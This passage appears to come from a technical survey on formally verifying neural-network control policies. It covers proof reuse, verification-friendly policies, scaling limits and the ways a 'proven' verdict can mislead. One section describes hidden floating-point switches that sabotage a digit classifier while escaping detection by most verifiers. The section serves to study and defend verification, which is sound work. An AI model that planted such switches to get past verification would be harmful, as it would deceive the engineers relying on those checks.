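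∀x: a ≤ x ≤ 2 ⇒ N(x) ≥ 0.6

for the tent-shaped policy, starting with a = 0. If ReLU(x − 1) is active, the output is 3 − x, which is at least 1, so this branch contains no violation. The verifier records that as a conflict. It then finds a counterexample in the other branch, such as x = 0.1. The case is false, but the conflict remains valid for every larger a, because raising a only removes inputs. At a = 0.5, the verifier can skip the active branch and check only that 2x ≥ 0.6, which completes the proof.

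Conflicts carry over whenever the new property is a relaxation of the old one. They are useful when the old property was false or undecided, because that result doesn't determine whether the new property holds.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on searches for the critical ε of a handwritten-digit classifier, reusing conflicts found at larger values of ε when checking smaller ones. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and the number of completed searches rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

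They also tested it on the 491 spacecraft queries that Marabou could not answer within five seconds. When a query took too long, they split its input region in half and reused its conflicts in both halves. This was 1.92 times as fast as starting again for each half. But it shared work between parts of one case, so the evidence for sharing between parameter values comes only from the digit classifier.

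### Reusing bounds and splits

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, reuse bounds from the middle of a network. They first find a box of values at some hidden layer from which the verifier can prove the desired output. For each new case, the verifier computes bounds only as far as that layer. If they fit inside the box, the proof is complete. (Fischer and colleagues call these boxes "templates", which have nothing to do with open numbers in a property.)

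In a seven-layer network with a box after the second layer, each match saves five-sevenths of the work. If 90% of cases match, the total work falls by 64%, which would make verification 2.8 times as fast if creating and comparing boxes took no time. The measured speed-up on a seven-layer digit classifier with a box in the same position was 1.83 times.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that reusing boxes at fixed layers slowed some checks by up to 14%, because few cases matched and the comparisons took time. A box that covers many cases must allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of them, which may make it too loose to prove anything. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample cases and abandons the boxes if they would not save time.

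*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses proof work when the network's weights change, rather than the property. Its tool, IVAN, saves the tree of splits from a branch-and-bound proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts the next proof from the remaining tree. In the paper's small example, IVAN computes bounds three times for the changed network, compared with nine for an ordinary proof. IVAN recomputes the bounds for the new weights, so an outdated tree can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

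| Method | What changes between checks | Tested on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | the disturbance to an image | image classifiers | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| FastCert | the disturbed pixels | image classifiers | 1.13 over fixed boxes |
| IVAN | the weights | image classifiers | 2.4 |
| IVAN | the weights | ACAS Xu | 3.8 |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | ε | digit classifier | 1.35 |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | part of the input region | spacecraft certificates | 1.92 |

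IVAN has the best result on a controller and could help engineers who must recheck a policy after every round of training. But its gains depend on the old and new networks behaving similarly, and thousands of further training episodes might change a network much more than rounding its weights to save memory does.

Shared boxes look less promising for policies because they save work only in the layers after the box, and many policies have few layers. The robot navigation networks, for example, had only two hidden layers.

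Even with these speed-ups, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, so a verifier that is four times as fast can handle only two more in the same time. For a nested template, choosing the cases well usually saves more time than speeding up each one.

### Policies designed for verification

Another option is to train a policy that is easy to verify. Trainify and the cell-based controllers of Kresse and colleagues do this by taking one fixed action in each box of states. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, use a linear formula in each box instead:

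action = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

The network receives the limits of the current box and outputs the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ, which are the same everywhere in the box. After training, an engineer can therefore run the network once per box and verify the resulting formulas, so the size of the network hardly affects the verification effort.

Linear formulas also need far fewer boxes than fixed actions to reach the same target reward:

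| Task | State variables | Boxes with formulas | Boxes with fixed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

Tian and colleagues' method verified all 26 combinations of task and network that they tested. Polar, a tool for conventional networks, verified 20, and Verisig 2.0, which cannot handle ReLUs, verified nine. The largest speed-up, about 438 times, was on a network with four layers of 200 units, where Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds and the new method took 3.3. For the quadrotor drone, the new method covered 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other two tools had completed only two steps when they reached the two-hour limit.

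The tools verified different policies, so these figures measure the benefit of a simpler policy as well as a faster method. The quadrotor needed only one box. Its policy has three actions with 13 coefficients each, or 39 numbers in total, regardless of the size of the network that produced them. This is a good reason to try a simple policy first, but it is weak evidence about tasks that need a complicated one. Even splitting the range of each of the quadrotor's 12 state variables in two would create 4,096 boxes.

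### Accepting a small probability of error

Engineers can also give up certainty and test random inputs, as RF-ProVe does in each of its boxes. The number of tests depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, not on the network's size. To be 99.9% confident that fewer than one input in a million fails, they need about 6.9 million tests without a failure. The result applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, and the remaining failures could all lie in one dangerous situation.

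Some tools combine sampling with computed bounds. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, adds probabilistic reasoning to linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe action within a region. Unlike some earlier methods, it does not assume a particular kind of noise. A probabilistic bound suits a property that may occasionally fail, but not one that must hold for every input.

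### Which policies are still out of reach?

The verified policies in the studies described so far are small. DeepRM has 20 units, and the Pendulum policy that Yang and colleagues verified has 700 hidden units and about 120,000 weights. A language model trained by reinforcement learning typically has billions of weights, and even one billion is about 8,000 times as many as the Pendulum policy has.

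The cost of verification depends on the policy's architecture as well as its size. A recurrent policy updates a memory, called the hidden state, at every step, so its action depends on the past as well as the current observation. The verifier should consider every hidden state that a real history could produce, but nobody has a practical way to compute that set exactly. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual over-approximations include hidden states that could never occur, which leads to false alarms. Dividing the hidden state into discrete levels also scales badly, because a memory of 16 numbers with ten levels each has 10¹⁶ possible states.

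The exact methods for ReLU networks do not apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers use attention, which weighs the parts of the input against one another through multiplication and exponentials, so fixing the state of every ReLU does not make the network linear. A transformer policy may also take in histories of varying length. The only verifier listed for transformers in Marzari and colleagues' comparison gives sound results for single decisions, but it needs substantial adaptation to work on a trained policy.

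The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. If each agent acts only on its own observations, an engineer can verify the agents separately and in parallel, but Marzari and colleagues leave open when these separate checks are enough to show that the team is safe. For example, two robots may each be right to enter an empty doorway but collide if they enter together. The method of Kouvaros and colleagues covers the whole group, for any number of agents, but only if the agents are identical and the number of steps is fixed.

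## When can a "proven" verdict mislead?

A proof covers only the formula, the network and the environment model given to the verifier. If any of these differs from what the engineer intended, the verdict can be correct but misleading. The verifier can also return an incorrect verdict.

### When the formula is wrong

The encoding mistake in the earlier work involves the requirement that Aurora eventually slow down if heavy packet loss persists on a link with a shallow buffer. Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation in runs of up to eight decisions, and longer searches exceeded their 24-hour limit. Amir and colleagues then reported a proof for runs of any length, but Yang and colleagues used Reinfier to show that Aurora can violate the requirement. They report that the earlier authors confirmed the encoding mistake, but do not explain what it was.

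Conflicting verdicts about "eventually" can both be correct, because the word can be formalised in different ways. Reinfier's liveness formula fails if k different states in a row all lead to bad actions, whereas Amir and colleagues' proof rules out five bad actions in a row. A run of four would falsify Reinfier's formula but leave the proof valid.

A constant history, in which all ten entries for each statistic are the same, could show that the requirement is false under either definition. If Aurora fails to slow down on such a history, it could receive that same input forever and never slow down. The history contains only three different numbers, and anyone can check the result by running the network once.

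Verdicts also conflict on the requirement that Aurora eventually speed up in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample with two decisions, while Amir and colleagues reported that Aurora never fails twice in a row to speed up. The two results cannot both be right for the same network and thresholds. Amir and colleagues write the latency limits with ε instead of a number, so they may have used tighter limits.

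Engineers can test an encoding on policies for which they already know the answer. A policy that always outputs −1 slows down at every decision, so the verifier should prove that it eventually slows down. A policy that always outputs 0 never slows down, so the verdict should be "falsified". If the verifier gets either wrong, the encoding or the tool is faulty. A second person can also translate the English sentence into a formula independently.

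A concise language such as DRLP probably helps, but Yang and colleagues' own paper contains two preconditions that, as printed, no input can satisfy.

### When no input satisfies the precondition

In one Aurora template, the latency ratio l runs from a parameter c up to 1.01. If c is above 1.01, the property covers no inputs, so it has no counterexamples and is vacuously true. If an engineer tried every whole number from 1 to 100 for c, 99 of the 100 cases would be proven only for this reason.

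The other is the Mountain Car property, whose position interval runs from −0.40 to −0.60. This is presumably also a misprint, because Yang and colleagues report "falsified" verdicts for it, and a property with an empty precondition cannot be falsified.

To catch such errors, an engineer can check whether any input satisfies P before asking about Q. For simple intervals, it is enough to compare the two ends. For anything more complicated, the engineer can keep the precondition and replace the postcondition with one that no output satisfies:

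```
c = 50
@Pre
[-0.01]*10 <= x[0][0:10] <= [0.01]*10
[c]*10 <= x[0][10:20] <= [1.01]*10
[2]*10 <= x[0][20:30] <= [100]*10
@Exp
y[0] < [0]
y[0] > [0]
```

The action would have to be both negative and positive, so any input that satisfies the precondition is a counterexample. With c = 1, the verifier should return "falsified". With c = 50, it returns "proven", which shows that no input satisfies the precondition.

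Checks over several decisions need this test at every depth k, because the transition condition can conflict with the state bounds. Suppose the tent-shaped policy N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) starts at x = 1, its action is added to the state, and the state bounds are 0 and 2. The requirement N(x) ≤ 1.5 is false for k = 1, since N(1) = 2. For k = 2, the next state would be 3, which is out of bounds, so no run of two decisions satisfies the precondition and the verdict changes to "proven". An engineer who checked only k = 2 would miss the failure at the first decision.

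### When a useless policy would pass

A property can cover many inputs and still be easy to satisfy. For example, a policy that always outputs the same number satisfies every robustness property and every monotonicity property, in either direction.

A trained policy can pass for a similar reason. The job scheduler DeepRM never waits when its queue holds five identical jobs, so no error in the resource readings can make it switch between starting a job and waiting. This would look like excellent robustness, but a good scheduler should respond to those readings.

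A loose tolerance has the same effect. Pensieve chooses among six bitrates, so its choice can never change by more than five levels. Every possible policy therefore satisfies a robustness property that allows a change of five.

The remedy is to combine robustness with requirements that force the policy to respond to its inputs. For example, no constant policy can both speed up in excellent conditions and slow down under heavy loss. The requirements are too weak if some constant policy would meet all of them, and an engineer can check this before verifying anything.

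### When the verified network is not the one in use

Eliyahu and colleagues verified a retrained ReLU version of Aurora, so a proof about that version does not apply to the original. Similar rewards are weak evidence of similar behaviour, since Amir and colleagues trained copies of Aurora that failed under different conditions.

Pensieve and DeepRM originally produced a probability for each action. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool handles only deterministic policies, so they trained variants that always take the most likely action. Zangooei and colleagues describe choosing actions this way as common practice once a policy is in use, so the variants may well match what an operator would run. But if the operator's software draws actions at random, a property proven for the variant may not hold for the policy in use.

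Suppose a scheduler's network gives "wait" a probability of 0.6 and "start a job" a probability of 0.4, and the state does not change while it waits. The deterministic version, which always picks the more probable action, waits forever. The random version starts a job within five decisions with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so it could pass a liveness requirement that the deterministic version fails. A proof that the deterministic version never starts a job in this state is correct, but the random version does so at 40% of its decisions and could therefore fail a safety requirement that the deterministic version passes.

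The safest approach is to verify the exact network file the operator will use, with a tool that supports the network's units. Verisig 2.0, for example, supports units with smooth, S-shaped functions. Eliyahu and colleagues advise designers to think about verification earlier and choose units that many verifiers support. They also suggest including any rules that override the network in the transition relation, so a proof covers the whole controller.

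### When the environment does not match the model

A proof over many decisions is valid only if the transition model allows everything the real system can do. Take the earlier example system, x′ = x − 0.25·N(x), for which the interval [0, 3] is an invariant. Suppose the real system also drifts upwards by 0.1 at every step. From x = 2.9, it moves to 2.975 and then to about 3.07, which is outside the invariant, and x then increases without limit.

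The engineer can add the drift to the model by letting each step add any amount from 0 to 0.1. The interval [0, b] is then an invariant only for b between 0.2 and 2.6, so the proof no longer covers starting states above 2.6.

Yang and colleagues recommend a permissive model for random environments, which Reinfier cannot otherwise handle. Like the model for Aurora, it allows more transitions than can really happen. They also note that an unknown environment has to be modelled first.

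Even with a permissive model, a proof may not cover every case that matters. The requirement about persistent heavy loss applies only while every recorded sending ratio is at least 2. On a link where the ratio alternates between 2.5 and 1.9, packet loss alternates between 60% and about 47%. Both rates are very bad for the user, but the precondition never holds, so a proof would guarantee nothing about Aurora's behaviour there.

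An engineer can look for mismatches between the model and the real system by recording the policy in use and checking each transition against the model. If even one recorded transition is impossible in the model, the proof does not cover the real system.

The opposite error is a "falsified" verdict based on a situation that cannot occur. Aurora's robustness tests included impossible values of individual inputs, but inputs can also be impossible in combination. Pensieve observes both the download time and the throughput of recent video segments. If a 4-megabit segment takes 2 seconds to download, the throughput must be 2 megabits per second. A verifier that treats the two inputs as independent could return a counterexample in which that segment takes 2 seconds to download at a throughput of 10 megabits per second.

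Many verifiers cannot express this relationship because it multiplies two variables. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing one of the linked inputs, which makes the relationship easy to express but limits the result to the values they fixed. Engineers can also try to reproduce each counterexample in a simulator and, if one turns out to be impossible, add the missing constraint and run the verifier again.

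### When the computer rounds

Verifiers generally analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, there is no way to store 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

In the 32-bit format, the same thing happens at 2²⁴. The order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once, and it can vary from run to run.

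*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if they contain whatever the network computes on the machine where it runs. Many tools achieve theoretical soundness by rounding their bounds outwards, but this does not guarantee practical soundness.

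To demonstrate the gap, they hid switches in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One switch was a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Three others reacted to the order of additions. The network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when a switch was triggered.

Szász and colleagues ran the order switches in eight environments, then tested whether ten verifier set-ups would notice each type of switch:

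| What the switch reacts to | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | the targeted format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With the easiest order switch, the network misread nearly every digit on one graphics processor when it handled images one at a time, but worked normally when it handled ten together. The set-ups that failed to detect the harder switches included several versions of CROWN, the family of methods behind α,β-CROWN.

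This is a serious problem if an engineer receives a policy from someone untrustworthy. It is less alarming for an ordinary trained policy, because the switches rely on adding and subtracting enormous numbers. When a computer adds n products in any order, the rounding error is at most about

n · u · (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in 32-bit arithmetic. For a unit with Aurora's 30 inputs, whose products have absolute values adding up to 100, the error is below 0.0002. For the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the same formula allows an error of 6, far more than the difference between 0 and 1.

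Later layers can amplify these rounding errors, but an engineer can bound the total error and prove a slightly stricter limit than required. If the margin between the two limits exceeds that bound, the requirement also holds for the rounded computation. This method doesn't work for a property that holds with no margin, such as N(x) ≤ 2 for the tent-shaped policy, because no stricter limit holds.

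Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they suggest running the network in a fully predictable environment and having the verifier use the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. Using more digits in the verifier alone would not help, because the network in use would still round its results.

### When the verifier has a bug

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, and a bug can make one report a property as proven when it has no valid proof. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible. Some verifiers instead produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

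To prove that the tent-shaped policy satisfies N(x) ≥ −0.5 for x from 0 to 2, the verifier splits on the state of ReLU(x − 1) and finds a contradiction in each branch. In the inactive branch, for example, the output y is 2x, so multiplying x ≥ 0 by 2 gives y ≥ 0, which contradicts y < −0.5. The certificate records the split and, for each branch, the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them up. This list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the branches cover every possibility.

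*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing all numbers as exact fractions, so that the checker never rounds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one set of multipliers grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. It illustrates the method with a worked example and makes no performance claims. A hard case may still need very many branches, each with its own multipliers.

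*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks certificates by removing unneeded facts that the verifier learned during its search. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

The checker also has to be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well as the proof. Researchers have since built a certified checker, which comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first for neural network verification, and proposes next connecting such checkers to languages like Vehicle and covering more verifiers, including those that give probabilistic guarantees.

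*TorchLean* (2026) brings this approach to Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds and certificates they export, so an engineer can use a fast verifier and trust only the small checker. Work to reproduce all of α,β-CROWN in Lean was still in progress in February 2026. *TorchLean* also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic, but users must still trust that the machine running the network matches it.

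Certificates protect against bugs in the verifier, but not against a badly written property. A checker would accept a proof of the empty Aurora case because 50 ≤ l and l ≤ 1.01 contradict each other. However, that proof uses none of the network's weights and no condition on its output. Once the unnecessary steps are removed, an engineer who reads the certificate can immediately see that the precondition is empty.
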